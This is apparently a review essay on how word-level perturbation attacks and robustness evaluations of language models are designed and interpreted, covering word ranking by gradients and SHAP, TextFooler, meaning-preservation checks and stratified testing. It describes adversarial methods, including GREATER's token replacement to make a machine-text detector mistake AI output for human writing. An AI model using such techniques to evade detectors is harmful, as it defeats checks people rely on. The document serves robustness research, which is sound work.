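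Ranking words by plain gradients did about as well as choosing them at random, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several slightly altered copies of the input. SHAP, which did better, estimates a word's contribution by hiding it together with many different sets of other words and averaging the changes in the model's output. This can reveal the importance of two words that duplicate each other, which deleting one word at a time may miss.

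The results for randomly chosen words are shown only on graphs, without exact figures, but the gradient results were similar enough to serve as a rough substitute. With typos from neighbouring keys, editing one word flipped 5.3% of RoBERTa's correct answers when SHAP chose the word and 2.9% when the gradient did. With ten edited words, the rates were 24.9% and 13.5%. Four typos in words chosen by SHAP flipped 14.9%, more than ten in words chosen by the gradient.

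The gap was still growing at ten words. It would have to close by the time every word was edited, because both rankings would then have edited the same words. The test therefore supports the budget explanation only in part. It shows that a good ranking has a large advantage under a limited budget, but it stops before the advantage disappears.

The kind of edit mattered too. When the edit removed the accents and other marks from Polish letters, editing ten words flipped 3.7% of RoBERTa's correct answers with words chosen by SHAP and 3.6% with words chosen by the gradient. A better ranking of words makes little difference if the edit rarely changes the output, whichever words are edited. An evaluator who tested only this kind of edit could wrongly conclude that SHAP was no better than the gradient at finding important words.

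The best ranking method may depend on the model, even among small classifiers trained on the same tasks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that SHAP gave the highest success rate for every number of edited words, but this does not hold for every classifier. On PolBERT, ten typos flipped 18.8% of correct answers with SHAP and 23.0% with a method that combines gradients with attention weights.

Both this study and the one by Yoo and colleagues suggest that the plain gradient is a weak guide to which words to edit, which counts against the view of Jin and colleagues that an attacker who can inspect the gradients can easily find the important words. An evaluator who reports a "white-box, targeted" attack based on plain gradients may have chosen words little better than at random.

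### Comparing complete attacks

An attack that ranks words can outperform another attack for reasons unrelated to ranking. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GREATER, which trains an attack and a detector of machine-written text against each other. The attack uses a surrogate model to score each token's importance, then replaces the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the detector mistakes the text for human writing. It then restores the original tokens one at a time, keeping each restoration if the detector is still wrong.

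Against a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a small multilingual model, GREATER succeeded on 96.6% of texts with an average of 63 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 72.3% with an average of 691. GREATER still succeeded on 69.1% when it used feedback from the surrogate instead of the detector. But the two attacks also find their replacements differently, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

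The restoration step also makes the share of edited words harder to interpret. Suppose an attack on the film review changes "film", "slowly" and then "moving", at which point the label flips. It then restores "film" and "slowly" and finishes with one edited word, just as if it had started with "moving". The two restored edits required queries but don't appear in the final text. An evaluator who compares rankings by the number of words changed should therefore count those words before restoration, or count the queries as well.

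### Choosing replacements when chance picks the positions

In a September 2026 study, Chan and colleagues compared different replacements at the same positions, whereas the other experiments compared different positions using the same replacement method. They took 300 Wikipedia passages and chose 5% or 30% of the token positions at random, which is 6 or 38 positions in a passage of 128 tokens.

At each position, the attack uses the gradient to list the 50 tokens that should raise the model's loss most. It runs the model on each and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. Since the control puts random tokens in the same positions, any difference in the results must come from the choice of tokens.

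The experiments covered four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The gradient attack did more damage than the random-token control in all six models, at both the 5% and 30% edit rates. On the smallest GPT-2, the average loss was about 3.92 for unedited passages. At the 5% rate, it was 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with the attack's tokens. At the 30% rate, it was 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with the attack's tokens.

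However, part of this rise is automatic. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a passage, where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. The appendix loosely describes it as a measure of how well the model predicts under a perturbed input, but the attack's formula calculates it on the edited passage, including any inserted tokens. An inserted token that makes no sense after the preceding words therefore raises the loss even if the model predicts the other tokens just as well.

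If the attack replaces six of 128 tokens and the loss at each of those positions rises from 3.9 to 12, the average loss rises by 6 × 8.1 ÷ 128, or 0.38, even if the model predicts all the other tokens as well as before. The measured rise with random tokens at the 5% rate was 0.89. The loss of 12 is invented, so we can't tell from this example how much of the measured rise came from the new tokens' own loss, but that share could be substantial.

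A related problem is that the attack, unlike the control, chooses tokens to maximise the same loss that Chan and colleagues report. A higher loss for the attack is therefore almost guaranteed, and mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

A better test is whether the attack changes the model's continuation more than random tokens do. Chan and colleagues measure this by counting the edits needed to turn one continuation into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one, so 0 means identical continuations. On the smallest GPT-2, the result was 0.25 for the attack and 0.18 for random tokens at the 5% rate, and 0.64 and 0.57 at the 30% rate. Across all six models, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08.

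The attack's advantage over random tokens is smaller when measured by changes in the continuation. At the 30% rate, the attack raised the smallest GPT-2's loss by 55% more than random tokens did, but changed the continuation by only 12% more. The inserted tokens do seem to affect more than their own loss, and the attack also changed GPT-2's internal activations more than the control did. But a different continuation is not necessarily worse, and these passages have no correct answers that could be used to count mistakes.

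The experiment also does not show that the gradient was responsible for most of the advantage over random tokens. In a separate test on GPT-2 at the 30% rate, Chan and colleagues varied the number of candidates. With only the candidate ranked highest by the gradient, the loss was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. The comparison is slightly uneven because an attack with only one candidate may leave more positions unedited.

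Much of the gain thus came from running the model on many candidates and keeping the worst. A black-box evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities could do the same with 50 random candidates per position. The experiment would need a control with 50 random candidates, as well as the one with a single random token, to isolate the value of the gradient.

### Larger models

All these comparisons used small models. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, and the largest models Chan and colleagues studied have about 1.5 billion. It is uncertain whether ranking gives a similar advantage on the much larger models that people now use.

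Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SHAP rankings computed on RoBERTa to choose which words to misspell. These typos flipped 34.6% of Llama 3.1's correct ratings of product reviews. But the paper reports no results for random words on these models, so choosing words at random might have done similar damage.

Some models also did poorly on the tasks before any edits. Llama 3.1 classified only 45% of the contract clauses correctly, although there were two possible labels. Removing accents, which hardly affected RoBERTa, flipped 21.9% of Llama 3.1's correct answers on this task. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any edit, wherever it is made.

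Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They used a language model to sort each prompt's sentences into five parts: the role the model should play, the directive that states the task, additional information, output formatting and examples. They then edited one part at a time, instead of single words, and compared the results with a control group. The table gives average success rates over five models and four tasks.

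| Part edited | Special characters inserted | Synonyms | Words deleted | Sentences rewritten | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.4% | 59.7% | 61.3% | 59.9% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Control group | 54.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 61.4% |
| Output formatting | 52.8% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 52.7% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
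| Role | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.4% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the control group as edits that leave every meaningful part of the prompt alone, and write that it had the lowest success rates. But in their own figures, the control group ranks third of six for every kind of edit, above formatting, examples and role. Its rates are also within one percentage point of the unweighted average of the five parts, which is what one would expect if the control edits fell on parts chosen at random.

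If the control group was in effect random selection, targeting the directive raised the success rate by 5 to 7 points for small edits. This is far less than the difference Jin and colleagues found on BERT, but the experiments are too different for a direct comparison. A directive contains many words, and an edit within it may still miss the ones that matter. The 23-point advantage from deleting the whole directive is weak evidence about robustness, because the model is no longer told its task.

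The success rates are probably too high. Zheng and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers after the edit by the total number of prompts, including any that the model would have got wrong without the edit. If a model fails on half the original prompts, an edit that does nothing scores 50%. Differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

They also tried keeping only the 20% of edited prompts whose perplexity had risen most over the original. For inserted special characters, this raised the control group's success rate from 54.2% to 61.2%, slightly above the 60.4% for unfiltered edits to the directive. Selecting unusual edits helped about as much as selecting the most important part of the prompt. An evaluator who filters only one group of edits could mistake the effect of the filter for an effect of targeting.

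Romanou and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but they put typos in randomly chosen words. Their results therefore do not show how much accuracy the models would lose if the same number of typos were in the words that matter most.

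## When an edit changes the correct answer

Random edits can also make a model look more fragile than it is, because some of them change the correct answer by replacing a word it depends on. In the film review, replacing "moving" with "touching" doesn't change the label. But if "tedious" replaces it, the review ends "the final hour is tedious and beautifully acted", and readers may disagree about whether it is positive. A model that switches to "negative" could well be right, but an evaluator who kept the old label would count the switch as a failure.

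Suppose an evaluator makes three random edits to each of 100 reviews that two models, D and E, both label correctly. The edits change the correct label of 10 reviews. Of the other 90, 25 have a model-critical word changed and 65 do not, and both models still label those 65 correctly.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among the 25 hits | 20 | 2 |
| Right answers counted as failures, among the 10 changed reviews | 8 | 10 |
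| Reported failure rate | 28% | 12% |
| Failure rate on the 90 reviews whose label still holds | 22% | 2% |
| Failure rate on the 25 hits | 80% | 8% |

The reported rate does not accurately measure how often each model fails when a harmless edit reaches a word it relies on. It is far too low for Model D and too high for Model E, because most of Model E's apparent failures are right answers. Edits that miss the words a model relies on lower the rate, and outdated labels raise it. The evaluator cannot tell from the reported rate alone which effect is larger.

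Let a be the share of edited texts whose correct answer has changed, r the share of those on which the model changes its answer, and t the true failure rate on the rest. Then

reported failure rate = (1 − a) × t + a × r

A perfect model has t = 0 and r = 1, so its reported failure rate is a. A model that answers "positive" to everything has a reported failure rate of zero on these reviews.

Making more random edits reduces the misses but changes the correct label more often. Suppose "moving" and "beautifully" are the film review's only answer-critical words, and a quarter of the replacements for either would change the correct label. Going from three random edits to ten raises the hit rate from 28.4% to 76.3%, but it also raises the share of draws that change the label from about 7% to about 24%.

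### How evaluators try to preserve meaning

Most evaluators restrict the replacements, often to words from a list of synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022), four widely used ways of generating replacements all produced a large share of words that broke the grammar or changed the meaning. One reason is that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. "Moving" can mean "touching" or "in motion", so a list may offer "mobile" as a replacement. Changing "the final hour is moving" to "the final hour is mobile" removes the praise. Jin and colleagues report a similar error by TextFooler, which changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

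Replacements chosen by the similarity of their word vectors can still change the correct answer. Opposites often have similar vectors in ordinary word embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, but Chiang found that a similarity threshold on words or whole sentences still allows replacements that change the meaning.

A part-of-speech filter removes some ungrammatical replacements but does little to keep the label correct. It would let "tedious" replace "moving", since both are adjectives, and "badly" replace "beautifully", since both are adverbs. It can also miss ungrammatical replacements. TextFooler turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues attribute this error to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

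The next safeguard compares whole sentences. TextFooler converts the text before and after an edit into embeddings and rejects the edit if the two embeddings are not similar enough. Jin and colleagues tested this safeguard by removing it and attacking BERT again on four datasets: two of film reviews (short ones in MR and long ones in IMDB) and two of sentence pairs (SNLI and MultiNLI).

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, with check | Accuracy after attack, without check | Similarity, with check | Similarity, without check |
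|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The attack became easier without the check. On short film reviews, it also changed fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and used fewer queries (131 instead of 166). In one review, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. "Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter apparently failed to exclude it.

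However, the check rejects edits using the same encoder that produces the similarity scores, so the scores were likely to be higher with the check even if it did not preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people to judge only the output of the full attack, so their experiment cannot show how many of the extra successes without the check were real model failures and how many came from edits that changed the correct answer.

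The check made almost no difference on sentence pairs. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sentences being short, since the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. The check can also fail on long texts, because changing one word may barely affect the embedding of the whole text even if it reverses the correct answer.

Small changes can also add up. Jin and colleagues describe the check as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the one just before it. If their program follows the pseudocode, four edits could each pass the check even though the final text differs greatly from the original.

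### What human judges found

Jin and colleagues also asked people to label a shuffled mix of original and attacked texts. They used 100 film reviews attacked to fool an LSTM and 100 sentence pairs attacked to fool BERT, with two native English speakers for each task. The attacked text received the same label as the original in 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs.

The attack flipped about 96% of the models' correct answers on both datasets, assuming that no wrong answer became right. If every disagreement between the human labels meant that an edit had changed the correct answer, and the sample was representative of all the attack's successes, the real success rates would be about 88% on film reviews and 81% on sentence pairs. Both models would still look very fragile at those rates.

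The adjustment is rough. With 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96% for the reviews and from 77% to 91% for the pairs. People also sometimes label texts with the same meaning differently, and Jin and colleagues do not report how often their judges did so on unedited text. TextFooler also stops at the first edit that changes the model's answer, so some texts whose edit changed the correct answer may also have had a valid edit that would have changed the model's answer.

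The lower agreement on sentence pairs may come partly from the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid with red hat is running", which entails "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct answer from "entailment" to "neutral", because the kid might be a boy. In a film review, the same replacement would rarely affect whether the review was positive. A rule for choosing synonyms can therefore work for one task and fail for another.

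Searching for edits that change the model's answer makes the problem worse. Suppose each review has 100 permitted versions, two of which change the correct answer, and the model is perfect. An evaluator who picks one version of each review at random will report a failure rate of about 2%. An evaluator who tries versions until the model's answer changes will report 100%, even though the model answered every version correctly. The judges' figures for TextFooler therefore apply to the edits that its search selected. Random edits from the same lists could change the correct answer less often.

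People can catch changes in the correct answer that automatic filters miss, but checking by hand is slow, so evaluators usually check only a sample. A fluent reader can check an edited film review, but a reworded benchmark question in chemistry or law may need someone who knows the subject to judge whether the answer has changed.

### Rewording whole questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded the questions instead. The study tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects; SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions whose answers are scored against clinical guidelines.

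For the lexical changes, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters replaced words with synonyms throughout each item, so the choice of words was neither random nor based on their importance to the tested models. For the syntactic changes, a grammar parser found which rearrangements each sentence allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. A program then picked one at random, and Llama applied it.

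Kostić and colleagues relied on instructions and templates to preserve meaning. They told Llama to keep the meaning and technical terms, and to list the words it changed. For SQuAD, they also told it to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. They do not report having people check whether the answers were still correct after the edits.

On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points after lexical changes and 1.64 after syntactic ones. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points. On AMEGA, scores fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language.

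Part of the fall on MMLU may also have happened because Llama replaced technical terms it had been told to keep. In their own example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". Llama changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed the wrong options "Homeostatic regulation" and "Expectancy-value" to "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". The correct option is still the best of the four, but a psychology student who knew Maslow's theory by name might hesitate too.

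To estimate how much of the fall in accuracy could be due to damaged questions, suppose the rewording made 18% of the MMLU questions unanswerable. If every model had to guess among four options on those questions and did as well as before on the rest, the accuracy of a model that originally scored p would fall by 0.18 × (p − 25%).

| Model | Original accuracy | Measured fall (points) | Fall if 18% of questions became unanswerable |
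|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The 18% is an invented figure, chosen to roughly match the average fall across all 23 models. It fits individual models imperfectly, and Qwen3-4B lost clearly more than the calculation predicts. But the calculation does reproduce the broad pattern that better models lost more. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models had larger falls on MMLU and took this as evidence that they were less robust. The larger models may instead have had more correct answers to lose. The ranking of the models on MMLU also hardly changed, as one would expect if the questions had become harder for all of them.

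None of this shows that the rewording damaged the questions, because models that recognised answers by their familiar wording could produce much the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, people who know the subjects would have to answer both the original and the reworded questions. If their accuracy also fell by several points, damage to the questions would explain at least part of the models' drop.

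The comparison between lexical and syntactic changes has a related weakness. In the Maslow example, the lexical version changes all four options and the syntactic version changes none, so the larger fall may reflect which parts of the question changed as well as the kind of change.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on paraphrased questions and found that they became robust as they approached high performance on a task. But even an excellent model will seem to fail if an edit changes a question's correct answer or makes the question unanswerable.

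### Open questions without a fixed label

A request for advice or an explanation has no single correct answer, so the evaluator needs another way to detect a drop in the reply's quality. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents TREvaL, which does this with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between replies to score each one.

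Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine, and edited 10%, 20% or 33% of each one at random. They misspelled words, swapped their positions or replaced them with synonyms. The model under test answered the original and the edited question, and the reward model scored both replies for helpfulness. The result is a drop rate:

drop rate = (score before the edits − score after the edits) ÷ score before the edits

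For Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, the average score fell from 63.6 to 49.9 when misspellings affected 33% of the question, a drop rate of 21.5%. Synonyms at the same level gave a drop rate of 2.7%.

Some of Wang and colleagues' edits change the meaning for a human reader, although they write that their edits leave it unchanged. One question, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", became "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?" The tested model replied that Vejonica is a small village in Serbia, and its score fell from 42.3 to 30.6. A reader who saw only the edited question might also take "vejonica" for an unfamiliar name. Reordering the words produced "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", and the model explained the word "what". This was a reasonable reading of the new question, but the score fell by half.

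The reward model scores each reply together with the question that produced it, so a garbled question can lower the score even if the reply is just as good. In the Veronica question, the edit replaced "of" with "that", which is not a synonym. The reply still said that Veronica is a woman's name of Latin origin meaning "true image", but the score fell by about a quarter. The reply was also shorter, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the edited question. Scoring both replies against the original question would prevent the edited wording from directly affecting the score.

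The reward model can also miss errors. When a colon replaced "of", the tested model wrongly called Veronica a variant of Virginia, and the reply scored 42.4, slightly higher than the original.

Drop rates are hard to compare between models because the reward model's scores have no natural zero. At the highest level of misspelling, the original Llama with 7 billion parameters lost 6.9 points, falling from 22.6 to 15.7, while Llama 2 Chat lost 13.7. The original Llama still looks less robust by drop rate, at 30.5%, because its score started lower. Adding 100 to every score would not change how the reward model ranks replies, but it would change the drop rates to 5.6% for the original Llama and 8.4% for Llama 2 Chat, which would reverse the order of the two models.

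### Edits that should make no difference

An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by editing only words that don't affect the correct answer. If "picture" replaces "film" in the film review, the label is still positive, so a model that switches to "negative" has clearly failed. The failure also shows that the model relies on a word it should ignore, which makes the word model-critical but not answer-critical.

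The evaluator still has to judge which words are irrelevant, and that depends on the task, as the "kid" and "girl" example shows. One safer method is to leave the question unchanged and add meaningless text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", in front of benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice.

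For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of right answers with the extra text minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues report the average of Δᵢ, which is the change in accuracy, and two other measures:

instability = the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls

If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another, its average accuracy on the two stays the same, but its instability is 40 points. The table gives results in percentage points for 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All six models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

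| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's success rate fell by almost 20 points on the worst tenth of questions, but gains on other questions cancelled the losses, so its overall accuracy did not change. In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked which vowel lacks a vertical line of symmetry. It answered Z, which is not a vowel, without the extra text, and correctly answered E when the text was added. In another, it correctly calculated 22 ÷ 2 + 9 without the extra text, but with the text it gave 11 + 9 as 19.

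Some of this movement would happen by chance. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs, two runs on the same question will disagree about 48% of the time, so an evaluator who ran each version once would see many flips that the edit had not caused. Even with 20 runs, picking the questions with the largest falls favours those whose scores fell partly by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the answers given without extra text, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0 points.

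The remaining changes were specific to each model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise cannot explain the lack of agreement between models. Knowing which questions break one model therefore helps little in predicting which will break another.

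A model's uncertainty was a better predictor. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, but uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

Zhang and colleagues added text instead of changing words in the question, so these figures are not failure rates for word edits. But the same cancellation can hide flips in any test that compares only accuracy before and after. The attack success rate avoids this by counting only right answers that become wrong, though separating those from chance changes requires repeated runs.

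Tests that use only irrelevant edits also miss some failures. The film-review classifier relies on "moving" and "beautifully", which both matter to the correct answer, so a test that edited only the other 18 words would rarely find its weakness. A model that answers "positive" to everything would pass such a test every time. To catch it, the evaluator also needs edits that deliberately change the correct answer, scored against the new label.

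## Designing an evaluation whose result can be interpreted

Evaluators should decide what they want to learn from a test before choosing black-box or white-box access and which words to edit. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) follows this order, with evaluators first defining their objectives, then running the test, then analysing and reporting the results.

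| Question | Access | Word selection | Score | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do ordinary typing errors cause mistakes? | Black-box | Random, imitating observed errors | Average failure rate | The model fails about this often for people who make similar errors |
| Can an outsider with an API make the model fail? | Black-box, with the outsider's query budget | Ranked with queries | Attack success rate | An outsider with this attack and budget can succeed about this often, and a better attack may do more |
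| How robust is the model in the worst case, or once its weights are public? | White-box and black-box | Ranked with gradients and with queries | Accuracy after every attack | Worst-case robustness is no higher than this |
| How fragile is the model when edits reach the words it relies on? | Either | Important and unimportant words separately | Failure rate for each group and for random words | The model fails this often when this kind of word changes |
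| How many word changes can the system always withstand? | Black-box is enough | Many random selections, combined by a vote | Certified accuracy | No change of up to this size alters the voting system's answer |

### Ordinary typing errors

To estimate how often typos cause mistakes, an evaluator should imitate the errors that people make. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected errors from Wikipedia's edit history by looking for words that an editor had changed by one character. They found 9,370 English pairs of misspelled and corrected words, then replaced the correct words in test sentences with the misspellings. Performance fell by an average of 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

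Some of these pairs are not typing errors. One German pair replaces "hören" (hear) with "hörten" (heard), which is spelled correctly but wrong in context. The list also doesn't show how often people make each mistake when they write to a chatbot, so the evaluator still has to choose an error rate. Records of what the system's users typed would be a better source, if the evaluator can get them.

Evaluators can also simulate typing errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, adds or drops letters, and swaps letters typed by different hands. People judged about 10 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout.

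The source of the errors can greatly affect the score. The table gives the accuracy of a small Gemma model on school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Share of words with errors | Typos that ignore the keyboard | Errors from Wikipedia | Simulated typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because they saw similar ones in training. But their simulator also leaves numbers and number words unchanged. If the other two methods change them, this may explain part of the difference on mathematics problems. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the three methods gave scores within 1.4 points of each other at the 40% rate.

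The simulator also chooses long words more often, with probability proportional to the square root of their length. In the film review, this raises the chance that a single typo falls on "moving" or "beautifully" from 10% to about 14%, mostly because "beautifully" has 11 letters. Realistic errors can therefore have a different hit rate from uniformly random ones, even though neither method uses information about the model.

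### Attackers with an API or with the weights

To test what an outsider could do, the evaluator should search for damaging edits with black-box queries and stop at the outsider's query budget. If the weights are public, or the evaluator wants to make a claim about the worst case, they should run both white-box and black-box attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues include computing effort in the threat model, and recommend checking that an attack does better with more computation. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 reviews with 50 calls per review, but only 35 with 500 calls. The larger search could have made the same first 50 calls and stopped, so the lower figure is a sign of a fault in the attack or chance variation in the model's answers. The evaluator should find out which before reporting either number.

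### Testing important and unimportant words separately

Random selection mixes a model's response to important words with its response to unimportant ones. In a stratified test, the evaluator measures the two separately:

1. Rank the words of each text by their measured effect on the model.
2. Divide them into a high-importance and a low-importance group, using a rule fixed in advance, such as the top 20%.
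3. Edit the same number of words from each group in separate trials.
4. Edit that number of words chosen at random from the whole text, with the same kind of replacement.

Suppose Models A, B and C from the earlier calculations all rank the film review's words as in the earlier example of ranking by deletion. The top 20% is four words: "moving", "beautifully", "but" and "acted". Any three of them include at least one of the two critical words, so every high-importance trial is a hit.

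| Words edited | Model A fails | Model B fails | Model C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three high-importance words | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Three low-importance words | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Three random words | 24.2% | 12.8% | 24.2% |

Models A and C have the same result when words are chosen at random, but the other rows show that Model A depends more on its important words, while Model C makes more mistakes when unimportant words change.

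The evaluator has to run the random trials too, because the random rate can't be calculated from the other two rates. About half of all random draws of three words contain words from both groups, and neither of the separate tests covers those draws. The random rate is the weighted average of the other two only when each trial makes a single edit.

High-importance trials can also be harsher than random hits, because they edit both critical words half the time, while only one in 18 random hits does. To measure the failure rate for typical random hits, an evaluator could edit one of the top two words together with two low-importance words.

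Ranking and testing should use different replacements where possible. Otherwise, a word may rank highly because one replacement happened to be damaging, and the test will count the same damage again. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) used about nine altered versions per word, including synonyms, related words and deletion, which would be enough to split between ranking and testing.

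Models are unreliable when asked which words matter, though asking them would take less computation. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They removed single words from the models' reasoning and found cases where this changed the predicted next word. They then asked the same model whether removing the word would change its prediction. The model wrongly said no for 10.7% to 79.7% of these words, depending on the model and the questions.

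In a similar test on the words of the prompt, the models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of influential words. Some of these denials may be right, because Jiang and colleagues measured whether removing a word changed the probability of the whole response, but asked the model whether the response's claim or numbers would change.

Human judgement wouldn't solve the problem either. People agreed that 87% of a sample of the denied words were superfluous to the reasoning, even though removing them had changed the next word. A ranking based on meaning would put such words in the low-importance group. The groups should therefore be based on measured effects, preferably on the correctness of the final answer.

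A high failure rate in the low-importance group may mean that the ranking missed some important words, that the edits made the text hard to understand, or that the model's answers vary between runs even without edits. Running the unedited text several times, as Rauba and colleagues do, shows how much of the failure rate comes from that variation.

### Comparing models

Comparing models is harder with stratified testing because different models may rely on different words. Suppose Model F relies on "moving" and "beautifully", and Model G relies on "hour" and "acted". Each model fails 80% of the time when an edit changes one of the two words it relies on, and 2% of the time otherwise.

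| Words edited | Model F fails | Model G fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model F's two words | 80% | 2% |
| Model G's two words | 2% | 80% |

Models F and G are equally fragile, but using Model F's ranking for both makes Model G look 40 times as robust. A ranking from a third model doesn't necessarily fix this, since that model may resemble one of the two.

If the evaluator instead ranks the words separately for each model, both fail 80% of the time. But the evaluator has then tested them on different edits, and one set may be harder than the other. "Moving" may have many natural synonyms and "hour" hardly any, so the edits to Model G's words may damage the sentence more.

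The evaluator can report both comparisons. Separate rankings show how each model does against an attacker who has studied it, and shared rankings show how the models do on identical texts. Another option is to combine the most important words of both models into one list and draw the edits from it, so that both models get the same texts. In this example the list has four words, and any three of them include at least one that each model relies on, so the hit rate is also the same for both.

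The choice of edit affects how models compare, even when words are not ranked. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. They ran each test once, so chance may account for some of these changes, particularly between models with similar scores.

### How many trials are needed

An evaluator who has only random trials can still estimate the failure rate on hits, q_c, by rearranging the mixture formula:

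q_c = (p − (1 − h) × q_n) ÷ h

Here p is the observed failure rate, h the hit rate and q_n the failure rate on misses. If the evaluator knows h and q_n, the standard error with N independent trials is

standard error of q_c = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N) ÷ h

For Model A, h is 28.4%, q_n is 2% and q_c is 80%, so p is 24.2%. With 1,000 random trials, the standard error of p is about 1.35 points. Dividing this by h gives a standard error of about 4.8 points for q_c. If all 1,000 trials hit a critical word, the standard error of q_c would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Matching that precision would take about 14 times as many random trials, or roughly 14,200.

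Much of the need for extra trials comes from not knowing which trials hit a critical word. About 284 of the 1,000 random trials did. An evaluator who could identify those trials and use only them would have a standard error of 2.4 points, and would need 3.5 times as many random trials instead of 14 times as many. It is therefore worth recording which words each trial edited and ranking the words afterwards.

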